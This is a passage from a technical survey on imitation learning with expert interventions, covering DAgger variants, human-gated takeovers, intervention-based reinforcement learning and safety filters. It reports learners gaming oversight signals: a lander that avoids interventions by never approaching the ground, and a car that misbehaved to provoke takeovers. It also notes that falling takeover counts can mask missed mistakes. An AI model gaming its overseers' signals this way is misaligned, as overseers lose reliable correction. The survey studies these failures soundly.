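Even with discrete actions, Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on the learner being able to represent the expert's policy, which a small model trained on a large model's transcripts may be unable to do. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that error can then grow with the length of the task, T. In some problems, logarithmic loss selects a policy whose distance from the expert grows in proportion to T, even though a good approximation is available to the learner. Any training objective that sums a loss over tokens can produce this factor of T, including the objectives that interactive methods use. A learner could in principle choose a better policy, but for one simple class of models the researchers prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient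 algorithm can avoid most of the growth.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that saw only part of the state and found that errors compounded strongly with task length under behaviour cloning, and less so under DAgger. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found that length had little effect when the learner could represent the expert. This suggests that the growth in errors came more from the mismatch between learner and expert than from a shortage of data, though the results come from separate experiments.

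Task length also matters when the demonstrations are flawed. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that usually acts well but takes a random wrong action with some fixed probability, and a learner that must match the expert without those slips. If the expert slips more than about once per trajectory, the number of recordings the learner needs grows exponentially with the task length T. With a 1% slip rate, 37% of 100-step recordings contain no slips, but only about one in 23,000 of 1,000-step recordings do. If the learner can query the same flawed expert on its own states, the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with T. The paper tests this on school mathematics problems, using a language model as the expert and making its output more random so that it is less reliable. Querying the model on the learner's own attempts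 worked much better than copying its solutions.

Interaction can also reduce how much the learner has to represent. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can repair any mistake. A learner with only recordings has to learn the complicated rule, whereas one that can query the expert after its own first action needs to learn only the repair.

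*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method called OVI. OVI uses the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action now and letting the expert continue. The learner's shortfall equals the value it loses at each step by taking its own action instead of the expert's, summed over the states it reaches. The learner therefore doesn't need to copy the expert's choice between two equally good actions, or habits that don't affect the outcome.

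The learner doesn't see rewards, so it has to find a useful value function from the expert's choices. OVI does this for one step of the task at a time:

1. The learner acts up to that step with the policies it has already trained, and the expert labels the states it reaches.
2. From a set of candidates, the method picks the value function under which the learner's choices look worst compared with the expert's.
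3. The learner shifts probability towards the actions that this function rates highly.
4. The method repeats the last two steps many times and averages the resulting policies.

The guarantee requires the set to contain the expert's value function, but the learner need not be able to represent the expert's policy. Although this relaxes what the learner must represent, long tasks still require many queries, because the number in the guarantee grows with the fifth power of T.

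Recordings alone can't replace the queries here. A learner that knows only which actions are valuable may choose an action that looks as good as the expert's but that the expert never took, and so reach a state the recordings don't cover. Viano and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which such learners perform much worse than the expert, however many recordings they have.

They also tested the idea on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a neural network with 64 units in each of its two hidden layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Each learner received either ten expert trajectories or ten rounds of labels on its own trajectories, and the researchers repeated every test with 50 random seeds. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI performed well even at the smallest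 width. An earlier value-based method that used only recordings generally deteriorated faster than OVI. DAgger also queried the expert on the learner's states, so its decline shows that interaction was not enough by itself. The tasks were small, and the researchers leave open whether the method works for language models.

### Predictions for agents built on language models

None of these theorems is about coding agents, so the following predictions are inferences. An agent that writes commands chooses discrete tokens, so the exponential results for continuous actions don't apply to it directly. If the agent is as capable as its expert and trains on enough good transcripts, the gap between their pass rates need not widen on longer tasks of similar difficulty. Both may still fail more often as tasks get longer. If the gap does widen, likely reasons are that the agent is too small, that the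 transcripts contain mistakes, or that the longer tasks require a more complex policy.

Foster and colleagues' bound still holds when actions are irreversible, because it already treats one disagreement as the loss of the whole trajectory. But irreversible actions make each mistake more harmful. A 2% failure rate may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a failed test but not if it is a deleted database. Irreversibility also changes which corrections are useful. Labels on the states after a deletion can't teach an agent to recover if recovery is impossible, so the expert would do more good by blocking the command or teaching the agent to avoid it.

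Querying the expert on the learner's own attempts should help most when the learner is much smaller than the expert or when the expert is unreliable. For a small learner, rewarding any command that keeps the task on course may also work better than requiring the exact command the expert would have typed.

The theorems compare a learner with the expert it copied, so these predictions don't apply when a developer stops approving the actions of an unchanged model.

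## Robots and cars whose supervisor takes over only when needed

A planning program can easily supply the labels that DAgger needs, but a person finds it hard. In Super Tux Kart, a person may steer away from the verge, see the learner's kart carry straight on, and turn harder. The label is then a sharper turn than they would have made if the kart had responded.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people steer well only when they can sense the vehicle's response. With a mixing rate β of zero, they get no such feedback. A higher β gives them control at random moments, which feels like a delay in the controls and tends to make them overcorrect, much as a pilot can make an aircraft oscillate by correcting for its last movement. Keeping β high for longer gives the human more control but brings DAgger closer to behaviour cloning, and testing different schedules for β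 on a real car is expensive and risky.

### The supervisor decides when to step in

In HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), either the learner or the human has full control at any moment. The learner starts with a policy from behaviour cloning, and then a loop begins:

1. The learner drives while the expert watches.
2. When the expert judges that the car is in an unsafe state, they take over, steer it back to safety and return control when they choose.
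3. The system records states and expert actions only during the takeover. It also records how uncertain the learner was when the takeover began.
4. After a set of drives, the learner retrains on all the expert data so far.

The recordings therefore contain complete recoveries by a driver who could feel the car respond. Unlike DAgger's data, they contain no labels for the learner's own driving, including the seconds before the takeover.

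The learner consists of several neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. Its "doubt" measures how much the proposals vary, and they tend to vary most where training data are scarce. HG-DAgger sets its threshold for risky states to the average doubt recorded at the last quarter of takeovers. It excludes earlier takeovers because they involved policies less like the final one.

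Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. Three learners started from the same policy, which had been trained to copy 10,000 expert actions, and then went through five more rounds of training, each with about 2,000 new labels. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behaviour cloning. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the human had less control. The researchers suspect that the human's labels got worse, though they didn't measure this. HG-DAgger's final policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states below the doubt threshold, and 7.5 when it started from similar states above it.

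Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car that drove among virtual obstacles. The behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The reported rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, so the gap between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into it. They also limit the method to tasks in which a person can spot danger and react quickly.

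### The learner asks for help

An HG-DAgger supervisor has to watch the robot all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the robot request a takeover, using two tests. The novelty test measures disagreement among several copies of the policy, much like HG-DAgger's doubt. The risk test uses another network to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state, giving less credit for slower success, and defines risk as 1 minus this estimate. The risk test catches familiar situations where small mistakes can cause failure, such as putting an object on a crowded shelf.

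The robot asks for help if either value exceeds its threshold. It takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median for states it has visited. Because this condition is stricter, human takeovers last longer and control switches less often.

The designer chooses a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the system sets each threshold at the value that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. In one experiment with this budget, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The request rate therefore depends heavily on the human's availability. If the system resets the thresholds as the robot improves, the robot will keep asking about its worst 1% of states, even if those states are no longer very bad. Gao and colleagues note that the method also depends on accurate estimates of novelty and risk.

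In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A human supplied 30 demonstrations and then took over through a keyboard during training. The researchers tested each finished policy both alone and with a human available. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help when it expects its action to differ from the human's.

| Training method | Who starts a takeover | Success alone | Success with a human available |
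|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

A policy's success rate with human help is a poor guide to how well it will do alone. Without a human available, the success rate fell from 100% to 57% for HG-DAgger's policy, from 100% to 73% for ThriftyDAgger's, and from 85% to 24% for SafeDAgger's, the same rate as behaviour cloning. These drops don't demonstrate compounding error, because the human did part of the work in the assisted trials.

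ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger may come partly from extra data. During training, its human supervisor took over less often but supplied about 44 actions per successful attempt, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger. More data can't be the whole explanation, because a version without the novelty test collected 35 actions per attempt and succeeded only 49 times in 100. The gap was smaller when a surgical robot learned to route a cable around pegs, a task where the two methods used similar amounts of human input. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10 of 15.

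Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks. With HG-DAgger, participants had no game and watched all three robots, which completed an average of 5.1. The researchers suggest that people struggled to monitor several robots at once.

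Later methods use other signals to decide when to ask for help. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a robot that plugs connectors into sockets predicts the force it should measure, and pauses for help when the measured force is too different. In *ASkDAgger*, the learner shows the human its plan and how uncertain it is, then uses the human's response to adjust the threshold for future requests.

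### When a takeover should begin

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, analyse how serious a mistake should be before the expert steps in. Suppose the expert takes over whenever the learner's action would lose more than p in expected total reward, compared with the expert's action. Let δ be the share of steps on which this happens, and ε the learner's error rate on the data from those steps. The learner's shortfall over T steps is then at most

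pT + δεT².

The first term covers the mistakes that the expert doesn't correct, and the second covers imperfect learning from the takeovers. If p is zero, the expert is always in control, δ is 1, and the bound is the T²ε of behaviour cloning. For a task with 100 steps, a loss of up to one point per step and an error rate of 1%, that bound is 100 points. This is the most the agent could lose anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. If raising p to 0.02 cuts takeovers to 5% of steps, the bound falls to 2 + 5 = 7 points. A supervisor who tolerates small mistakes can therefore teach better than one who is always in control. In practice, a human can only guess how large a loss an action will cause.

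Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of when the expert takes over. One of them, *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying in an unfamiliar position. A scripted program, acting as the expert, took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. The researchers trained a separate copy of the robot's policy on the recordings from each takeover step, using the same number of expert actions each time. The copy trained on takeovers at the very start succeeded without help 42% of the time, compared with 78% for the copy trained on takeovers at step 80. Much of the data from early takeovers covered parts of the task that the robot could already do.

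TimelyDAgger tries to automatically find a good moment for a robot to request an expert's help. The robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method uses successful demonstrations to learn the main ways in which the model's internal features vary. It requests help when the current features depart from that pattern by more than a threshold, and the expert then completes the task. The method then adjusts the threshold for the next attempt. It lowers the threshold if the expert's first movements undo the robot's last ones, because the request probably came too late. It raises the threshold if the robot would have moved much as the expert did, because the request probably came too early.

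The researchers tested this on 11 simulated tasks and three models, in 15 combinations. Each robot had trained in a narrow range of conditions and then met objects in new positions or of new kinds. With equal numbers of expert actions, robots trained with TimelyDAgger succeeded most often without help in 13 of the 15 combinations. In one cube-stacking task, they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 49% for training on complete demonstrations and 29% for training on takeovers that began after a failure. About 88% of TimelyDAgger's expert actions in that task dealt with the part that had changed, compared with 49% for complete demonstrations and 24% for takeovers after a failure.

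Takeovers after a failure did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations. Zhao and colleagues label this method "human-gated", but they used a fixed rule to decide when a failure had occurred, and a person might have noticed trouble sooner. They also tested a real robot that picked up a cable, passed it between its grippers and plugged it in. TimelyDAgger again did best, though these results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials.

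*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies supervisors who react late. If a robot drifts off its path and the expert takes the controls just before it hits a tree, the robot learns from the recording to avoid trees at the last moment. The recording contains no example of correcting the drift when it began.

To measure how delayed takeovers affect learning, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger. People can't control such a body well, so a trained expert policy took their place and intervened once the learner's recent errors added up to a set limit. A higher limit meant a later takeover. With datasets of equal size, the learner earned an average reward of 4,165 after short delays, 3,714 after average delays and 3,343 after long ones. Its runs ended early about three times as often with the longest delays as with the shortest.

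Waiting helped in the drawer task but hurt here because the two studies measured the delay from different points. Zhao and colleagues measured it from the start of the attempt, before anything had gone wrong, whereas Zhu and colleagues varied how much error the expert let build up before taking over. Both results favour taking over close to when the learner first needs help.

Zhu and colleagues also developed a method that learns from late takeovers, and tested it with human experts in three simulated driving tasks. The experts rated how late each takeover was, from 1 for a response to a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they failed to prevent. The method compares short stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover should contain more error than one that did not, provided the expert was at least as tolerant of error during the stretch that led to the takeover. From many such comparisons,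 the method estimates how bad each action is. It trains the learner to copy the expert's actions and, elsewhere, to avoid actions it estimates to be bad.

On a four-lane highway, this policy crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, and travelled nearly twice as far. Some of the gain came from extra unsupervised drives. Without them, the rate was 50%. With less accurate ratings of delay, the rate was 58%. The advantage was smaller at a roundabout, where 24% of drives ended early compared with 36% for HG-DAgger, and smallest at an intersection, where the rates were 40% and 45%.

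### How long a takeover should last

Once an expert takes control, the robot follows the expert's path. If the expert keeps control well after the recovery, the recording becomes an ordinary demonstration, full of states that the learner might not reach alone. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) identifies this as a drawback of long takeovers, even though they produce cleaner data.

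Wang and Kantor's remedy is to add artificial states around the expert's recorded path, each with movements that lead back to it. Pomerleau did something similar for a van by shifting its camera images, but Wang and Kantor match the size of the shifts to the policy's own errors. They estimate these errors by comparing the policy's proposed movements with the expert's, and by simulating how far the robot strays when the two are blended.

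The researchers tested the idea with a motion-planning program as the expert. A simulated arm with three links had to reach a target among obstacles. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 68% of trials, while HG-DAgger rose from 80% after one round to 87% after five. Adding the artificial states to the same takeovers improved HG-DAgger's results by an average of 2.8 percentage points. In a more realistic simulation of a robot reaching for an engine lever, HG-DAgger did no better than behaviour cloning, at about 58%. Most collisions happened within the first second, so takeovers covered few of the relevant situations. Artificial states raised success to 69% after one round and 63% after two, though these averages are imprecise because they come from only three repeats. The experiments show that the missing states matter, but not how much of the problem came from long takeovers, because the researchers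 didn't vary takeover length.

*AutoIntervene* (2026) automatically returns control from the human to the robot once the robot's state and proposed action again resemble the demonstrations. A human who returns control by pressing a button may do so well after the robot could have coped. Over seven tasks, two rounds of training with the automatic method raised average success by 49.1 percentage points, more than training with manual handovers did. Switching can also cause a sudden jump from the robot's path to the human's, which Huang and colleagues smooth out by editing the recording.

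ThriftyDAgger is designed to make takeovers longer, and it still produced the best policy in its own comparison. Its designers assumed that the main burden on a person is being interrupted, in which case it makes sense to collect plenty of data each time. If time at the controls is the greater burden, a short takeover that covers only the mistake and the recovery is better.

### Whether silence means approval

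HG-DAgger learns nothing directly from the steps on which the supervisor leaves the robot alone. Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer et al.) does use those steps, treating them as good except for the ones just before a takeover, which it treats as bad. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that people take time to react. Even the beginning of a takeover can therefore include undesirable states.

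Longer delays do more damage. In the highway task, Zhu and colleagues had Expert Intervention Learning treat a step as good only if no takeover followed within a generous window of 30 steps. The resulting policy drove fast and crashed or left the road every time. The same rule did less harm at the roundabout, where the policy completed as many drives as HG-DAgger's and had fewer early terminations.

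Whether a supervisor steps in also depends on what they expect the robot to do. *MILE* (2025) models a person who must decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action. They step in only if their own action seems considerably better than the one they expect from the robot. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to brake may therefore not intervene, so the lack of a correction is evidence about the supervisor's expectations as well as the robot's driving.

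Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how a robot's success rate affects the way people correct it. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and could push it towards the right hole. The arm followed fixed paths that would succeed 25% of the time for some participants and 75% for others. When the arm moved directly towards its goal, people corrected the better robot earlier, with 14% of its path left, compared with 5% for the worse one. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and correct it later. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

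This complicates an assumption in Zhu and colleagues' driving experiments, that supervisors react more slowly as a policy improves. They raised the target delay themselves to imitate growing trust, so their results don't show that trust slows reactions. They did see experts miss mistakes, or wait to see whether the car would recover. The shape-sorting study doesn't rule out a decline in attention either, because each robot's ability stayed fixed and participants had no other task.

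Even when a supervisor is paying full attention, a lack of intervention doesn't mean the robot is behaving well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor steps in when it descends too fast near the ground. The lander could avoid interventions by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and a learner trained only to avoid interventions never approached the ground. Many bad policies avoid interventions when the supervisor objects only to disasters, whereas only one policy would if the supervisor objected to every departure from the best action. The researchers' solution is to prefer, among policies that avoid interventions, one that stays close to the robot's original training.

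An intervention is unreliable evidence that the human's action is better than the robot's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. According to a reference estimate of each action's value, the human's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

### What a falling number of takeovers can mean

A supervisor usually takes over less often as a robot trains. This can happen because the robot makes fewer mistakes or because the supervisor catches fewer of them, so a drop in takeovers doesn't by itself show that the robot has improved. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

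| | Mistakes per hour | Share caught | Takeovers per hour | Mistakes missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Later, with a better robot | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Later, with a less attentive supervisor | 20 | 45% | 9 | 11 |

Takeovers halve in both later cases. If the supervisor then leaves, the first robot makes half as many mistakes as it used to, while the second is no better than when it started. The lander's takeovers would fall to zero even if it never landed. When the robot requests takeovers itself, changing the budget or thresholds can also reduce them.

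Results also depend on how takeovers are counted. *I3L* (2026) records both the number of takeovers and the share of time they occupy, because one can be lower while the other is higher. Compared with HG-DAgger, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers per successful attempt during training but more than twice as many human actions. *I3L* also tracks each operator separately, so that a change of supervisor isn't mistaken for a change in the robot.

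The most direct way to check whether a robot needs fewer corrections because it has improved is to test it without help. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels in HG-DAgger's final round and attributed this to the learner getting better at avoiding danger. Their simulated tests of the policy driving alone support that explanation. Where unsupervised tests would be dangerous, a second person could review recordings for mistakes the supervisor missed. This would also protect the training data, because a method that treats the absence of a correction as approval will teach the robot to repeat those mistakes.

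## Robots that keep learning by trial as human interventions taper off

Methods like HG-DAgger train a robot to copy what a human did after taking over. As *SimPT* (2026) points out, these methods don't learn directly from the success or failure of the robot's own attempts. The robot therefore tends to stop improving when the corrections stop, and it is unlikely to become much better than the person it copied.

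In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well it did. It tries different actions and shifts its policy towards those that lead to the most total reward. A robot that receives both human takeovers and rewards can learn from the human early on and from its own results later.

### Takeovers combined with a reward for success

Luo, Xu and colleagues built a system of this kind, HIL-SERL, and described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which later appeared in *Science Robotics*.

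Before training, a person steers the robot arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier learns from these to recognise success in camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The robot receives a reward only when the classifier detects success. The person also records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations.

The robot then attempts the task repeatedly while the person watches and takes over when necessary. The system keeps two datasets: one contains the demonstrations and every human action from the takeovers, and the other contains everything that happens during training, including the robot's own actions. Each training batch takes half its examples from each dataset, so human actions still make up a large share of each batch after hundreds of attempts by the robot.

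HIL-SERL doesn't simply copy the human actions. It learns a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would choose there, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Repeated updates pass information about success back from the last step to earlier ones. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates, whether a human or the robot first tried them.

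Because γ is below 1, faster successes are worth more. If γ is 0.98, a reward of 1 is worth 0.36 from 50 steps away and 0.60 from 25. A robot that finds a quicker route than the human's will therefore learn to take it instead.

The human takes over often at first and less often as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues found that robots learned faster when the human made specific corrections and otherwise let the robots explore. They advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the value estimates then become too high for poor positions that led to success only because the human stepped in.

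The tasks ranged from assembling a shelf to flipping an object in a pan. Most needed between 1 and 2.5 hours of training. For comparison, the researchers trained robots with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. They then tested each policy without human help, in 100 trials per task. These are some of the results:

| Task | Hours of HIL-SERL training | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
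|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HG-DAgger averaged 54% over the ten tasks that used this comparison. HIL-SERL had extra information to learn from, because HG-DAgger did not use the classifier's label for each attempt.

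In the tasks for which the researchers plotted it, the share of time under human control fell to zero during HIL-SERL training but did not fall consistently during HG-DAgger training. The tests without human help confirm that the HIL-SERL robots had improved.

The early corrections still mattered. When the researchers replaced all takeovers with 200 demonstrations, success fell from 100% to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard.

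Trial and error also taught the robots to recover. When someone forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot picked up the object again and continued. When the dashboard panel jammed, the robot lifted both arms and approached again. Luo and colleagues credit this to exploration, which put the robots in such situations during training. They give these recoveries as examples and did not measure how often they worked. They also did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings, and they are unsure whether the method would work on much longer tasks.

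A separate team later got far worse results from HIL-SERL. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, adapted its public code to their own robot and tried five new tasks. The trained policies succeeded in 0% to 17% of unassisted trials, and HG-DAgger did better on every task. At pushing a T-shaped block into position, HG-DAgger succeeded 87% of the time and HIL-SERL 17%. Shorter training may be part of the reason. The team's method, ReF-HIL, reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes, less time than HIL-SERL had originally needed for most tasks. Still, the result suggests that HIL-SERL's perfect scores depend on careful setup.

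ReF-HIL learns a separate set of values from successful human actions and uses them to stop the robot from undervaluing those actions. It also keeps the robot's choices close to what a human might do, but the robot can pick the highest-valued action within that range. Its final success rates were between 92% and 100%. In a cable-routing task, a robot that was also penalised for differing from human-like actions within the permitted range succeeded 45% of the time after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. Each condition had only one training run, but the result fits the idea that copying helps a robot at first and can later hold it back.

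### The takeover as a penalty

For some tasks, such as unfolding a cloth, it is hard to write a program that measures success. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the human's decision to step in as the reward signal. If the human takes over at step t, the action at step t − 1 gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. The robot learns to avoid takeovers, and the value function passes the penalty back to the earlier choices that led to them.

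The robot can outperform an imperfect expert because people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car trained with RLIF learns to avoid getting into that position instead of copying the late braking.

The researchers prove that the learner's shortfall, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

min(A, B) + δε/(1 − γ).

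A is the shortfall of the expert's own policy, and B is the shortfall of the policy the expert uses to judge the robot. ε is the larger of the rates at which the learner differs from these two policies, and 1/(1 − γ) acts like a task length. The expert steps in when the robot's action is worse than their own by more than δ. The matching bound for DAgger has A in place of min(A, B), so RLIF's bound is lower only when the policy the expert judges by is better than the one they act on.

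A test with a simulated two-legged walker shows how much it matters that the expert judges well when to step in. The simulated expert scored about 20% of the reference score when it controlled the walker, but it decided when to step in using a separate, more accurate estimate of each action's value. RLIF's learner reached 103% of the reference score, compared with 12% for HG-DAgger's. When the expert stepped in at random, RLIF's learner reached only 19%.

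The researchers also tested RLIF on a real robot with a human supervisor. The robot learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success in 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

RLIF doesn't directly reward the robot for finishing a task. Like the simulated lander that never approached the ground, a robot could avoid penalties by doing nothing, unless the supervisor also steps in when it stalls. If training continued after the supervisor left, every action would earn 0, including new mistakes, whereas HIL-SERL's classifier could still distinguish success from failure.

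### Cars trained with a human copilot

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a car in simulated traffic with a method called HACO. A person sat at a steering wheel and took over when the car drove badly. The car received no reward for progress or penalty for crashing. It learned to value the human's actions above the ones they replaced, and to avoid takeovers.

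HACO applies a penalty at the first step of each takeover. If θ is the angle between the learner's action and the human's, with each action written as a vector, the penalty is

1 − cos θ.

It is close to 0 if the two actions nearly agree and 2 if they are opposites.

Without the penalty, the learner headed straight for the edge of the road. The human had always taken over there during training, and the human's driving had high value, so the takeovers made a dangerous action look good. When the learner drove alone, it left the road and never reached its destination. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* when they gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control. Their learner misbehaved to make the human take over.

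Proxy Value Propagation removes the learner's incentive to seek takeovers by setting target values directly. During a takeover, the human's action gets a target value of +1 and the learner's replaced action gets −1, so the action that causes a takeover has a low value. The value function then spreads this information to states where nobody intervened.

Both research teams tested their cars on unfamiliar roads with no human involved. The table also includes SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method that received rewards from the simulator and had no human supervisor.

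| Method and study | Steps under human control | Collisions during training | Success alone | Collisions per drive alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, Li and colleagues | 8,316 of 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| Proxy Value Propagation, Peng and colleagues | 14,600 of 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| HACO, Peng and colleagues | 19,200 of 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| HG-DAgger, Peng and colleagues | 39,000 of 51,000 | 56 | 5% | 1.98 |
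| SAC, both studies | None of 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |

HACO's training took about 50 minutes. The human copilot prevented many crashes during training, but the finished cars were no safer than the one SAC trained. They also had more collisions than human drivers, who averaged 0.16 per drive in the first study and 0.39 in the second. Li and colleagues add that HACO's car learned to drive slowly because people tend to slow down when they rescue a car from danger.

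HACO's success rate fell from 83% in the original study to 14% in the second, although all three of its designers worked on both. In the second study, the human used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and HACO had only one training run. Results from one supervisor and one training run are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work elsewhere.

### Large vision-language-action models

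_π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies the same combination to a model that has already learned many tasks from demonstrations. Its method, called RECAP, was developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts a task, people label the outcome, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain before success, and the predicted number rises when the robot makes an error. RECAP uses these predictions to mark which actions were better than expected. The robot's model trains on good and bad actions together with their marks, so that it can later produce the better ones on request.

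On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

In *VLA-Precision* (2026), a model trained with corrections and rewards succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. Two models trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 61 and 50, even though they had more demonstrations. The need for human intervention fell during training on all five tasks.

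Corrections can also make a capable model worse. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a large model proposes movements and a small network learns to adjust them. In a phone-charging task, the large model alone succeeded 90% of the time. After training with human takeovers using an earlier method, RLT, the combined system succeeded only 58% of the time without human help. Training on about three times as much data raised this to 97%.

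How RLT records takeovers may explain the drop. It replaces the large model's proposal with the human's action, so the small network sometimes practises on human actions but receives only the model's proposals once the human leaves. BEE keeps both the proposal and the correction, and learns how a human would change one into the other. It keeps the robot close to the human's corrections where these are consistent and allows more freedom where they vary. After the same amount of practice as RLT, BEE succeeded in 100% of unassisted phone-charging trials and in 85% to 90% of trials on three other tasks.

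### What a robot needs in order to practise

A robot can learn from its own attempts only if something judges whether they succeeded. The HIL-SERL researchers sometimes had to collect extra examples because their classifier mistook failure for success, or the reverse. Methods that rely on human takeovers need a reliable supervisor instead. Peng and colleagues assume that the human pays attention throughout training and always demonstrates good actions. They report that poor demonstrations harm learning.

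Failed attempts must also be safe enough to repeat. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. In *ALOE* (2026), a human steps in when the robot is about to drop or damage a phone. HIL-SERL limits how the arm moves when it touches things, so it can explore without breaking delicate parts.

After each attempt, a person or machine has to prepare the next one. HIL-SERL uses either a programmed movement or a person. A robot can still need this preparation long after people stop correcting it. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) reports a six-hour session in which a robot practised largely by itself while an AI model judged the results. A person still had to restore the scene in 30 of 456 attempts. Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 72%.

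Practice can waste a lot of time even when failure is harmless. *UniIntervene* (2026) suggests that slow, unproductive exploration is a bigger problem than catastrophic failure. Its system detects when a robot has stopped progressing and provides some of the corrections a human would otherwise give.

A coding agent can meet these conditions if it works on a disposable copy of a project with good automated tests, but not on a live server, where some mistakes are permanent.

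## Agents trained behind a safety filter that is then removed

When failures are too dangerous to repeat, a designer can put a safety filter between the agent and its environment. The filter blocks actions that could cause an accident, and the agent learns by trial and error from the rest. This protects the agent during training but also removes the experience that would have taught it what to avoid.

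### How a safety filter works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought safety filters into reinforcement learning from formal verification, which proves mathematically how programs will behave. The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. Before training starts, a program works out the states from which the agent can still obey the rule, whatever the environment does next. The filter blocks any action that would leave this set of states and otherwise doesn't interfere. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the filter has to make it brake while it still has room to stop.

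If outcomes are partly random, the filter blocks an action when its risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

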